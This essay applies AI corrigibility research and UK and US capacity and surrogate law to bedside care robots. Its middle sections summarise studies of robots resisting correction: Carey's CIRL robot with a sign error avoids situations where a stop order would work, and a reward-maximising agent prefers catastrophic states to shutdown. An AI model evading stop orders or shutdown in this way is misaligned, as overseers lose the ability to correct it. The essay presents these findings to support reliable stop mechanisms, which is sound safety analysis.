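If waking her carries a penalty of more than 3 points, a question that she answers only half the time isn't worth asking, even if her answers are always right.

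The value of asking a resident depends on which mistakes she makes, as well as how many. If she is half asleep and mumbles yes to everything, she gives the wrong answer whenever her hip is hurt, which is 20% of the time. Asking her is then worth 2, the same as not asking, so the robot has woken her for nothing. If she made the same share of mistakes at random, whether or not her hip was hurt, asking would still be worth 5.2. Staff who approve whatever a machine proposes cause the same problem.

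Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more hopefully, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, someone who wrongly refuses one in ten turns worth +10 would wrongly accept a turn worth −30 only about once in 730 times. Asking her would be worth about 7.2. This assumption may suit an alert adult, but an important decision doesn't make a patient less tired or sedated.

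They also derive a formula for the gain from asking, for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution:

Gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U and σ² is its variance, which measures how unsure the robot is. π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, and its slope π′ measures how strongly her reply depends on the action's real value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her replies don't depend on U, the slope is zero and asking can only lose value. If they follow U closely, the gain from asking grows with the robot's uncertainty.

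A robot that is certain of U therefore has reason to defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, but that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) formalize the game more rigorously. Both repeat the original warning that a robot has less reason to defer when it is very sure what someone wants and considers that person irrational.

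When a patient's speech or movements are hard to interpret, software that learns from her replies may wrongly treat her as an unreliable judge of her own interests. A stroke, for example, can garble a woman's yes and no without affecting her judgement. The designer should fix the microphone or give her a better switch rather than let the robot consult her less.

Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it defer more but also made it less useful to the person. This loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot did best when its stated uncertainty matched its real uncertainty.

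### Silence as information

The calculation for missing answers assumed that the resident's silence had nothing to do with her hip. But she may not reply because she is in pain or distress. Suppose she answers 60% of the time when a turn would be good for her, but only 10% of the time when her hip is hurt. Overall she still answers half the time, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If she is silent, the probability that her hip is hurt is now 0.18 / 0.5 = 36%, up from 20%. Turning her would then be worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 30 = −4.4. The table shows how much this changes the value of asking.

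| Reason for silence | Robot turns her after silence | Robot leaves her alone after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to her hip | 5 | 4 |
| More common when her hip is hurt | 2.6 | 4.8 |

The better default depends on why the resident is silent, and a designer cannot tell this from her overall response rate. The designer would need records of what staff found when they checked on silent residents.

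In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. A bedside robot could also use the patient's breathing, face or grip on the rail. These signs can show that silence probably means distress, which gives the robot a reason to hold still and call someone. They are a poor substitute for a yes, because a sleeping or heavily sedated patient would also look calm.

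### When the robot's model is wrong

So far the robot has known what could matter to the resident and has been unsure only about tonight. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the robot's picture of her preferences is incomplete, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers her preferences from them. They proved that, unless her orders are always right, a robot with a correct model can serve her better than one that follows every order, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

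This advantage can disappear if the model leaves out something the resident cares about. Suppose it covers only skin damage, pain and sleep, and she refuses to lie on her left side because she would be facing the wall. The robot cannot represent that reason, so it treats her refusal as a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

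Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order at first, for ten orders in their simulations. After each one, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features nearly always would, so if the robot often would not, it is probably missing features and should keep obeying. This check improved the results of robots with missing features without worsening those of the others.

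The check suits requests about things like how far to raise the bed. If the patient refuses to be touched, the robot should stop at once, whatever its model predicts. Milli and colleagues also conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because their models of people will almost certainly be wrong in places.

A programming error can do more damage than a missing feature. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns a person's preferences while trying to satisfy them. A risky action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is always worth +1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's software has a plus sign where it should have a minus sign and therefore scores the −50 as +54.

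The faulty robot always takes the risky action. This ends badly in 5% of all cases and loses 2.5 points on average, which is more than the person could ever gain from the game. Adding a stop order doesn't help, because the robot uses the same faulty scores to decide whether to obey it.

Carey then made the stop order bypass the scores, so that the robot always obeyed it. A person who gave sensible orders could now expect to gain 0.9 points. But when the faulty robot could avoid situations where the stop order worked, it did, and the losses returned. Rewarding the robot for shutting down also failed, because a robot with no fault then shut itself down instead of doing useful work.

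Software that mistook a grimace for a sign of comfort would cause the same trouble at the bedside. The robot could ask the resident more often, but it would weigh her answers using the same faulty scores. A stop button wired directly to the motors would still work, which is a good reason to build the stop function as a small, separate part that engineers can test thoroughly.

*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that together ensure a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. One is that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily, and another is that the agent knows what the person has observed. The second will often fail in medicine, since the resident can feel her hip and the robot can't. A robot might still stop correctly when that condition fails, but the proof no longer applies.

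*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a "no-go" result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its set-up, shutdown earns zero reward, but an error in the reward function gives a positive reward to some states that people consider catastrophic. The agent therefore gets more reward by reaching one of those states than by shutting down.

### How a robot estimates its uncertainty

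The calculations also need a source for figures such as the 20% risk of a painful turn. A language model can give each possible action a confidence score, but it may give a wrong action a high score. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses these scores, even when they are unreliable, to produce a set of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. One of their examples is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

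1. The designers collect a calibration set, a sample of situations in which a person has marked the right action. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. In each situation, the language model proposes four actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The designers subtract the model's confidence in the right action from 1. The result is high when the model did badly.
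4. They sort the 400 results and choose a cut-off. For a success rate of 85%, this is the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.93, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.07. The resident says "Move me over a bit", and the model gives 0.70 to moving her left, 0.20 to moving her right and less than 0.07 to each other option. Two options remain, so the robot asks "Left or right?" If moving her left had scored 0.95, the robot would have moved her without asking.

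The method works because the right action reached the threshold in about 85% of the calibration situations. If new situations come from the same source, it should reach the threshold about as often. When it does, the robot either takes the right action because it is the only option, or asks a person, who can pick it from the options. Ren and colleagues also adjust the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky calibration set, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

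The guarantee still holds with a poor language model, but the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour the last options on the list regardless of their content. With it, KnowNo still reached its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed the task only 76% of the time. Without help, these rates were 62% and 51%. A robot could work out that the resident wants to move left and still hurt her shoulder during the move.

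The robot also needs a lot of help to reach these rates. A robot arm sorting toy food according to a simulated person's tastes completed 74% of the trials, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method needed even more questions for similar success, but this many would still be a lot for a sick person to answer. Ren and colleagues also assumed that the person always helps faithfully, which a drowsy patient may not manage.

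An 85% success rate would be unacceptable for most physical care, and with a higher target the system asks more questions. The method also treats all mistakes alike, so fetching the wrong blanket counts the same as turning the resident onto a broken hip. The designer therefore has to estimate the harm of each action and set a stricter target where a mistake would injure the resident.

### Patients who differ from the calibration data

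The guarantee applies to the average over all situations, so the robot can meet it while doing very poorly for a minority. Suppose 90% of the calibration situations involve residents who speak easily, and the robot's options include the right action in 93% of these. The other 10% involve residents who have trouble speaking after a stroke, and the options include the right action in only 13% of those. The average is still 85%, so the robot meets its target.

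If a hospital then moves the robot to a stroke ward where half the patients have trouble speaking, the average falls to 53%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new situations don't come from the same source as the calibration data. The robot also might not ask more often, because if the language model is highly confident in a wrong action for these patients, only that option remains and the robot acts without asking.

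Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration data from its own user at home, so that the data would describe the right person. But labelling the data in their own study took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and about four hours for 400 multi-step examples, which is a lot to ask of a patient. Her needs may also change suddenly. After a fall, for example, it may be dangerous for the robot to move her based on answers she gave last month.

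*Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate a robot's estimates of its own risk remain when conditions change. All the tests were simulated. A robot arm, controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, fetched a block from a drawer or sorted objects on a cluttered table. Changes in lighting, surfaces, clutter and camera quality made these tasks harder than those used in training.

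A supervising program estimated the probability that the robot would fail if it carried on. Below 20%, the robot continued. Between 20% and 50%, it paused and looked again. At 50% or above, a conventional motion planner took over. Ghaleb and colleagues had calibrated these estimates on separate cases to better match the actual failure rate. They compared this supervisor with no supervisor and with a cruder one that used uncalibrated uncertainty scores and intervened more readily.

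| Results under changed conditions | No supervisor | Calibrated supervisor | Uncalibrated, more aggressive supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 57.5% | 77.2% | 89.5% |
| Runs with a collision | 71.7% | 66.9% | 43.4% |
| Interventions per run | none | 11.5 | 21.6 |

All the methods succeeded every time in familiar conditions, so tests in those conditions would not have revealed the difference. Calibration reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success from about 30 percentage points to 10. Even with these better estimates, the calibrated supervisor allowed a collision in two thirds of the runs, and some collisions happened while the robot was pausing or the planner was in control.

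Ghaleb and colleagues present the calibrated supervisor as a compromise, because interventions take time and complicate the system. For a robot that touches patients, the more aggressive supervisor looks better, since an extra pause usually does far less harm than a collision. But these interventions were automatic. If each one were a question to the patient, she would have to answer more than 20 questions during a single task.

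### The burden of being asked

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured how much effort it takes people to answer questions and built that effort into a feeding robot's decisions. The robot has to pick up food it may not have handled before. It can choose one of six ways of using the fork and learn from each success or failure, or it can ask the user which one to use.

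The researchers first ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations and 89 people without them. For about an hour and a half, participants answered questions from a pretend robot by identifying a food, drawing a box around it or explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. Some questions arrived while they were adding numbers or transcribing a video. They then rated the effort, mental demand and time pressure.

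Average workload, on a combined scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 for the group with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Banerjee and colleagues used the ratings to train a model that predicts the workload of the next question without body sensors, based on the kind of question, what else the person is doing and the questions she has already been asked.

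The robot then weighs this predicted workload against the risk of choosing the wrong movement. It makes a pessimistic estimate of how well its highest-rated movement will work and an optimistic one for the runner-up. It asks when the runner-up's estimate is higher by more than the predicted workload multiplied by a factor that the designers set. A run of recent questions can raise the predicted workload, and the gap between the estimates must then be larger before the robot asks again.

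Nineteen people tried the robot with plates of banana, carrot and cantaloupe, three pieces to a plate. One had multiple sclerosis, and the others had no mobility limitations.

| Average result | Never asks | Asks selectively | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces picked up, out of 3 | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions per plate | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Mental workload, from 1 to 5 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 3.03 |

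The selective robot usually asked about the banana, which is soft and hard to pick up, and handled the other foods by itself. Compared with never asking, it needed about three questions for each extra piece it picked up. Compared with the selective robot, always asking took about eight more questions for each further piece. Most people would probably rather lose a piece of melon occasionally than answer that many questions.

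These questions were about how to pick up the food, not whether the person wanted it. A robot may reasonably stop asking how to hold the fork once it has learned, but it still has to let the person refuse each mouthful. The bite-timing system in *WAFFLE* reduces a different burden, having to signal when ready for a bite.

A robot that uses a workload model to decide when to ask may ask disabled people too much if its designers leave them out of the training data. In a simulation, Banerjee and colleagues trained the model only on people without limitations, then judged the results by the workload of people with limitations. The robot asked about 73% of the foods and scored 0.27 on a combined measure of success and workload. When the training data also included people with limitations and therapists, it asked about 67% and scored 0.37. The comparison rests on only three simulated runs per model.

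Unlike the group as a whole, the participant with multiple sclerosis gave consistently low ratings for effort and mental demand, however the robot behaved. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who often asks for help in daily life may find a robot's questions less tiring. A group average is therefore only a starting point for deciding how often to ask a particular patient. The study's measure includes a weight for how much a user values successful bites over fewer questions, and the user is the best person to set it.

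## Who can approve when the patient cannot answer

The people in the feeding trials could all answer the robot's questions, but the silent resident may be unable to, however well the robot times them. Someone then has to find out why she is silent, because the reason determines whether anyone else may answer for her.

### Four reasons for silence

A microphone records the same silence from four kinds of patient whom a nurse would treat very differently.

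| Patient | Can she make this decision? | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep or sedated | Usually, once she is awake | Wait if that is safe, or wake her if the matter is important enough |
| Aware but unable to communicate | Perhaps, but nobody knows what she has decided | Look for a signal she can control, such as a blink |
| Lacking capacity for this decision, for example because of dementia | No, though she may be able to make others | Explain it more simply, then have a person assess her |
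| Never had capacity for such decisions, for example because of a profound intellectual disability from birth | No | Ask people who know how she shows comfort and distress |

Sedation usually wears off within hours or days, so a decision that can wait should be left until the patient can make it. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding for a patient to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when.

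A woman who has never had capacity cannot have written a valid advance directive, and others have no earlier decisions from which to work out what she would choose. She still likes and dislikes things. Her sister may know that she hums when comfortable and goes rigid when something hurts, and staff should tell whoever programs the robot about these signs.

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. Under the Act, someone who cannot communicate a decision by any means counts as unable to make it, even if her mind is clear. If she can reliably blink yes or no, this rule does not apply to her. A patient could therefore lose the legal right to decide what happens to her body because an eye tracker was badly placed.

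### Awareness without visible signs

Some patients who seem unconscious after a brain injury can follow instructions in their heads. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested for this at six centres in several countries. They asked patients to imagine an action, such as opening and closing a hand, and used brain scans or scalp electrodes to check whether brain activity changed in time with the instructions.

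Of 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed the instructions on at least one of the brain tests. Another 112 patients did respond visibly to commands, but only 43 (38%) passed a brain test. The tests missed most of the patients known to follow commands, so a negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

The true rate among all unresponsive patients may differ from one in four. Many participants joined because their families had heard about the study and contacted the researchers, according to the Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024). No professional guidelines specify how to test for this kind of awareness, and most centres cannot offer the test.

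A robot in an ordinary ward will therefore rarely have a test result to rely on. It should announce each movement to an unresponsive patient as it would to anyone else, since she may hear it. A patient who can imagine a hand movement on request may still be unable to weigh up a treatment, so someone else has to decide for her unless staff find a way for her to answer.

### How staff assess capacity

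Under the Mental Capacity Act, staff must presume that a patient has capacity until someone establishes that she probably lacks it. She lacks it if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do one or more of these things: understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate her decision. Before concluding that she lacks capacity, staff must take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as using simple language or pictures. An unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity.

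Suppose a nurse tells the resident that her hip will get sore if she lies on it until morning. If the resident replies that she knows this and would rather have a sore hip than lose sleep, she probably has capacity, even though the nurse would choose differently. If she replies that the nurse is trying to throw her out of her house, she may not have understood. She needs to remember the explanation only long enough to decide.

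Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A patient confused by an infection may lack the capacity to decide about being turned in bed on Tuesday night but have it on Thursday. A robot's record that marks her only as lacking capacity is therefore dangerous. The record also needs to include the decision, the date, the assessor's name and a time for reassessment.

Who assesses a person's mental capacity depends on the decision. According to the mental health charity Mind's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, friends and family can assess capacity for simple everyday matters, but a doctor or other health professional may have to assess it for medical treatment.

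In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues suggest that software might judge capacity more fairly. They point out that doctors are far more likely to find that a patient has capacity if she agrees with them. But software that learned from doctors' past assessments would probably learn the same bias. Burton and colleagues also describe doctors as checking whether a choice fits the patient's earlier character and whether it seems reasonable by society's standards. A program built on those criteria would score a patient lower for changing her mind or having unusual reasons, though English law protects both. Software could usefully alert a nurse that a patient seems more confused than yesterday, and leave the capacity assessment to the nurse.

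### The order of decision-makers

Clinicians look for authority in roughly this order:

1. The patient's own current decision, if she has capacity to make it.
2. A valid advance directive that covers the situation.
3. A surrogate whom she appointed.
4. A default surrogate, usually a relative, whom the law authorizes to decide if she appointed nobody.
5. Her best interests, as judged by clinicians or a court.

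Some exceptions to this order depend on dates. In England, a patient's advance refusal of a treatment becomes invalid if the patient later gives someone a lasting power of attorney (a document appointing a surrogate) that covers the same treatment. A robot that stored only the refusal would follow it even though it was no longer valid.

The UK Parliament also set conditions on advance refusals. The patient must be at least 18, have capacity and specify the treatment, in everyday words if she wishes. The refusal does not apply if the circumstances she specified are absent, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she did not foresee would have changed her mind. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. A robot could check for a signature, but a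 person who knows something about the patient is needed to judge whether she would have foreseen the current circumstances.

In England, people can use an advance decision to refuse a treatment but not to demand one, although staff must consider a request for treatment when they judge the patient's best interests (Ruck Keene, 2026, *Advance Decisions*). If the resident once wrote "please let the robot turn me every night", her note is good evidence of what she wanted, but it does not oblige anyone to turn her.

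American law gives relatives much more power than English law does. State laws differ, and the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model that states can adopt. Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reported that Utah was the second state to adopt it, after Delaware. Utah's version took effect on 1 January 2026.

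| Situation | England and Wales | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| The patient appointed nobody | The person providing the care usually decides, in her best interests | A default surrogate decides |
| She has a husband | Staff consult him if that is practicable and appropriate | He comes second on the list of default surrogates, after any adult she has identified for the role |
| Her relatives disagree | Staff weigh their views, and a court can decide | The majority within the highest-ranking group usually prevails |

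Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025) lets a default surrogate act only if the patient has no appointed agent or guardian with the necessary authority, or if that person is not reasonably available. Alabama's list of surrogates differs from Utah's. *Default Surrogate Consent Statutes*, from Adventist Bioethics, gives Alabama's order as spouse, adult children, parents, adult siblings, the nearest other adult relative, and then the attending physician with an ethics committee. A manufacturer therefore cannot install the same contact list in every robot it sells.

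The two countries also tend to apply different standards. American surrogates generally have to use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If they don't know what she would have decided, they use her best interests instead. Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. English decision-makers use best interests throughout, but must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. When a patient's views are well known, the two standards usually lead to the same decision.

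### Support instead of substitution

Many disability advocates reject the later steps in this order. They rely on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty called on states to replace substituted decision-making with support for the person's own decisions. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their view of her best interests.

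According to this argument, a capacity test takes away a disabled person's right to decide because she does badly on a test that other adults don't have to take. The English Act partly addresses this objection by requiring staff to help her decide before they find that she cannot. If she still fails the test, someone else decides, and her wishes become one of several considerations.

The objection is strongest for people who can express something, even if few others understand them. A patient whose speech is garbled may need her brother to interpret. The Uniform Law Commission defines supported decision-making as help, from people the individual chooses, in making or communicating a decision. A robot should list the brother as her supporter, with his phone number, and call him before it calls a surrogate. It should ask him what his sister is saying, not whether he approves.

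A patient under anaesthetic can no longer be helped to make his own decision, so someone else has to make it for him. The committee's approach still affects which question that person should try to answer.

### Emergencies

Clinicians may treat a patient in an emergency without anyone's approval. American law generally allows this only if the patient cannot decide, delay would endanger her life or seriously harm her, nobody with authority can respond in time, and clinicians know of no refusal that covers the treatment. In England, the Mental Capacity Act protects staff in both routine care and emergencies if they take reasonable steps to establish whether the patient has capacity (fewer when they have only minutes to act), and reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests.

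The exception covers only treatment that cannot wait. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen to stop a haemorrhage may not also remove a harmless cyst. The exception ends when the patient can decide again or when someone with authority to decide for her arrives.

The exception does not apply when the patient is known to have refused, because clinicians are assuming she would agree to be saved. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger, since most people would agree, but it has no basis if she has already refused this treatment for this situation. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* cite a High Court case about blood transfusion to support the rule that a competent adult's advance refusal stays binding after she loses capacity.

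Clinicians often cannot tell whether a refusal is valid. In England, they may give life-sustaining treatment, or act to prevent a serious deterioration, while a court decides. They also have legal protection under the Act if they treat without being satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, or if they withhold treatment because they reasonably believe that one does.

All these protections depend on what a person reasonably believes, and an expired timer cannot replace that belief. If software treated every unanswered message as an emergency, it could get permission for anything by asking while the patient was asleep. Turning the resident an hour late is not an emergency, even if she does not answer. If she has stopped breathing normally, that is an emergency whether or not the robot has asked her anything.

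### The "Do Not Resuscitate" tattoo

In 2017, doctors in Miami had to decide whether to follow a "Do Not Resuscitate" tattoo across an unconscious patient's chest. Holt and colleagues described the case in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, *An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo*. The man was 70 and had chronic lung disease, diabetes, an irregular heartbeat and a high level of alcohol in his blood. The tattoo included what looked like his signature. He had no identification, and the hospital could not find any relatives.

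The doctors at first decided not to honour the tattoo, citing "the principle of not choosing an irreversible path when faced with uncertainty" (quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site). They gave the man antibiotics, fluids, drugs to raise his blood pressure and pressurised air through a mask, and asked the hospital's ethics consultants for advice. Holt later told Claims Journal (2017) that they had done enough to keep him alive while they talked.

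The ethics consultants advised the doctors to honour the tattoo because they thought it most reasonable to infer that it expressed a real preference. Holt mentioned that the man had underlined "not", signed the message and placed it where someone would have to press on his chest, all of which supported this inference. The doctors then wrote an order not to resuscitate him.

Hospital social workers obtained a copy of his official Florida order, which matched the tattoo, only after the decision had been made, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *'Do Not Resuscitate' Tattoo Raises Ethical Issues*. He died without chest compressions or a breathing tube.

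The advice was controversial. ACEP Now's *Do Not Resuscitate Tattoos* (2018), an article for emergency physicians, argues that the tattoo was neither legally nor ethically sufficient because nobody had witnessed it, it did not specify which treatments he refused, and he could not easily change it. The article recommends treating first when a patient's wishes are unclear, since doctors can withdraw treatment later. Live Science's *Man's Unusual 'Do Not Resuscitate' Tattoo Sparks Ethics Debate* mentions a 2012 report of a man who had a similar tattoo because he had lost a bet, but who did want doctors to resuscitate him.

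The lost bet is a good reason not to let a machine obey a tattoo. But treating first also has a drawback, which the emergency physicians tend to understate. Luckily, the Miami patient stayed alive until the ethics consultants replied. If his heart had stopped sooner, the doctors would have had to choose between letting him die on uncertain evidence and resuscitating him against his stated wishes.

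In England, the tattoo would have failed as an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment because it had no witness and no statement that it applied even if his life was at risk. It would still have been strong evidence of his wishes. A machine that only checked for a valid document would have missed this evidence and continued treatment. A machine whose camera detects such a message should urgently call a doctor and show them the image, while any treatment that keeps the patient alive continues.

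### Instructions built into a device

An implanted device can act against a patient's wishes without anybody noticing the conflict. Burton and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional patient, Joe, who has a pacemaker and an implanted defibrillator that can restart his heart. He obtained a do-not-resuscitate order some years ago and now has early dementia. His cardiologist tells him that a restart would be very painful and that his heart would probably fail again, so the device would have to restart it repeatedly. Joe asks for the defibrillator to be switched off at his next visit, but changes his mind once he is home.

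Neither his doctor nor his wife is sure that he understood the explanation, so somebody should assess his capacity to make this decision, preferably at the time of day when he is clearest. If he has capacity, his latest decision counts. If he lacks it, his earlier order matters more than what he says now, though what he says is still evidence of what he wants.

Staff might follow Joe's order while the defibrillator in his chest tries to restart his heart, because the device has no access to his medical record. A hospital can prevent this conflict without artificial intelligence by requiring the doctor who writes the order to discuss the defibrillator with the patient and record a separate decision about it.

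Burton and colleagues draw two design lessons from medicine. The first is that consent is a continuing process, and a deliberately inefficient one, because patients need time to reconsider. A manufacturer that sends an update to every implant at once may save time by assuming that patients agreed to it when they received the device, but their condition or wishes may have changed since.

Burton and colleagues' second lesson concerns decisional-executive capacity, which is whether a user is fit both to make a decision and to carry it out in a way he will be happy with later. When Joe asks a cardiologist to switch off his defibrillator, he only has to make the decision. The cardiologist carries it out and can notice if something seems wrong. If Joe could switch it off from his phone, he would also have to find the right setting and avoid pressing the wrong button.

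One proposal is to build "advance directives" into technology, so that people can plan for times when their judgement is poor. Its simplest example is a 15-minute delay before an e-mail goes out. For Joe, a delay before the defibrillator switches off would give him time to change his mind and a clinician time to talk to him. The delay would need a firm limit, because otherwise a manufacturer or an anxious relative could wear him down by repeatedly asking if he is sure. If he reverses his request, the change should take effect at once, since he may need the device that night.

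### A procedure for the machine

While the resident can still answer, staff should ask her about actions the robot may need to take, record whom she wants them to call, and enter how long each action can safely wait. Staff can discuss night-time turning with her daughter in the afternoon, so nobody has to wake the daughter at three in the morning to ask about it.

Each step in the table has some basis in existing systems or is still a proposal.

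| Step | What the robot does | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Try the patient again | Asks in simpler words and in another way, such as on a screen, and checks whether she is asleep or sedated | Gangaraju's medication robot repeats and rephrases its prompts |
| Check the record | Looks for refusals, standing permissions, advance directives, appointed surrogates and their dates | Doctors in Oregon can search an online registry of end-of-life wishes; interpretation by a robot is only proposed |
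| Call a clinician | Asks a nurse or doctor to find out why she is silent and, if necessary, assess her capacity | EthEl, the Andersons' reminder system, e-mails an overseer; Utah's prescribing software passes cases to physicians |
| Contact people with authority | Calls supporters and surrogates, describes the action and gives the clinician their answers | Only proposed |
| Wait until a deadline | Calculates how long it can wait before delay causes harm | EthEl uses times that the overseer enters; a deadline for surrogates is only proposed |
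| Act safely meanwhile | Watches the patient and does only what a clinician has approved for the wait | Some closed-loop devices have fallback modes; a general rule for robots is only proposed |
| Log the decision | Records the question, every call, the answers, whose authority it relied on and what happened to the patient | Devices commonly store event logs; a record of who had authority is only proposed |

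The deadline for finding someone who can decide depends on the treatment. Suppose an infusion pump is due to start a new drug for a patient who is too drowsy to answer. Her doctor judges that a delay of more than 90 minutes would harm her. A nurse would need 15 minutes to arrive and 10 to set up the infusion, and the hospital keeps another 15 in reserve. That leaves 90 − 15 − 10 − 15 = 50 minutes to find someone.

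If the pump's software called five people one after another and gave each 15 minutes to reply, it would need 75 minutes. It should call them all at the start, but rank their answers by legal priority when it passes them on. A yes from the patient's brother after five minutes is not enough if the patient appointed her daughter to decide for her and the daughter still has 45 minutes to answer.

The Uniform Law Commission's model law also links waiting time to urgency. It treats a surrogate as "reasonably available" if someone can contact her without undue effort and she is willing and able to act in time, given how urgent the patient's situation is. A daughter on a nine-hour flight would be available to decide about surgery next week but not about the infusion.

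While it waits, the software should not begin the contested treatment in small steps, because even half a dose is treatment without approval. The software can measure the patient's blood pressure if she has already accepted monitoring, and alert staff if her condition gets worse. A clinician should then decide whether the change shortens the deadline or makes the case an emergency.

### An unreachable surrogate

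In Utah, if the patient's daughter does not answer, the clinician can turn to the next eligible person. In England, no relative automatically takes the daughter's place. The clinician decides in the patient's best interests, after consulting anyone it is practicable and appropriate to consult.

Under English law, a patient who appoints two daughters to make decisions can appoint them "jointly", so that both must agree, or "jointly and severally", so that either can decide alone. If the document doesn't specify, the law treats the appointment as joint. A robot that recorded one daughter's yes as approval under a joint appointment would be wrong, and it could not detect the error from her answer. The record therefore has to include the terms of the appointment as well as the phone numbers.

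### Relatives who disagree

Suppose a patient in Utah has three adult children who share authority because nobody ranks above them. Under Utah Code's *Disagreement among default surrogates* (2025), the clinician follows the majority of those who have given their views, if she reasonably believes they are fulfilling their duties as surrogates. If one child says yes, one says no and the third has not replied, someone must make a reasonable effort to get the third child's view. If the group stays evenly divided, other state law applies.

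Software could count these votes, but it could hardly judge whether a son is acting in his mother's interest or for his inheritance. The software should report the disagreement to the clinician and leave the treatment on hold if that is safe.

The software should also always keep calling after someone approves. If each of the three children independently had a 50% chance of saying yes, the chance of at least one yes would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, while a majority would approve only half the time. Accepting the first yes would heavily favour treatment, even though no one had chosen that policy. The log should therefore include refusals and unanswered calls as well as the approval.

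### A patient who resists care she agreed to earlier

Two years ago, a resident who still had capacity agreed in writing that a robot could wash and turn her if she developed dementia. She now has severe dementia and pushes the robot's arm away. The procedure finds her signed agreement, and her daughter says yes on the phone.

The robot should still stop. The resident's agreement shows what she used to want, but her resistance is evidence of what she feels now. In England, anyone judging her best interests has to consider both. She may also be pushing because of something her agreement never covered, such as a new pain in her shoulder. A nurse can look for the cause or get help from a carer the resident likes.

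Using force requires further justification. Under the English Act, staff restrain a patient if they use or threaten force to do something she resists. They may do so only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the force must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Similar limits apply to a surrogate who authorizes restraint. The harm from a missed wash will almost never justify force. The need to treat a deep, infected sore might, but a clinician at the bedside should make that judgement and stay there, because the patient's reaction may change from moment to moment.

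The reverse case is harder. Suppose she had made a valid advance refusal of antibiotics for life-threatening infections if she developed severe dementia, and she now holds out her arm for the drip. Ruck Keene points out that an advance refusal may bind doctors even if the patient indicates, after losing capacity, that she does not want it to. Under the Act, she can withdraw it only while she has capacity. But it also becomes invalid if she does "anything else clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining her fixed decision, and that clause does not mention capacity.

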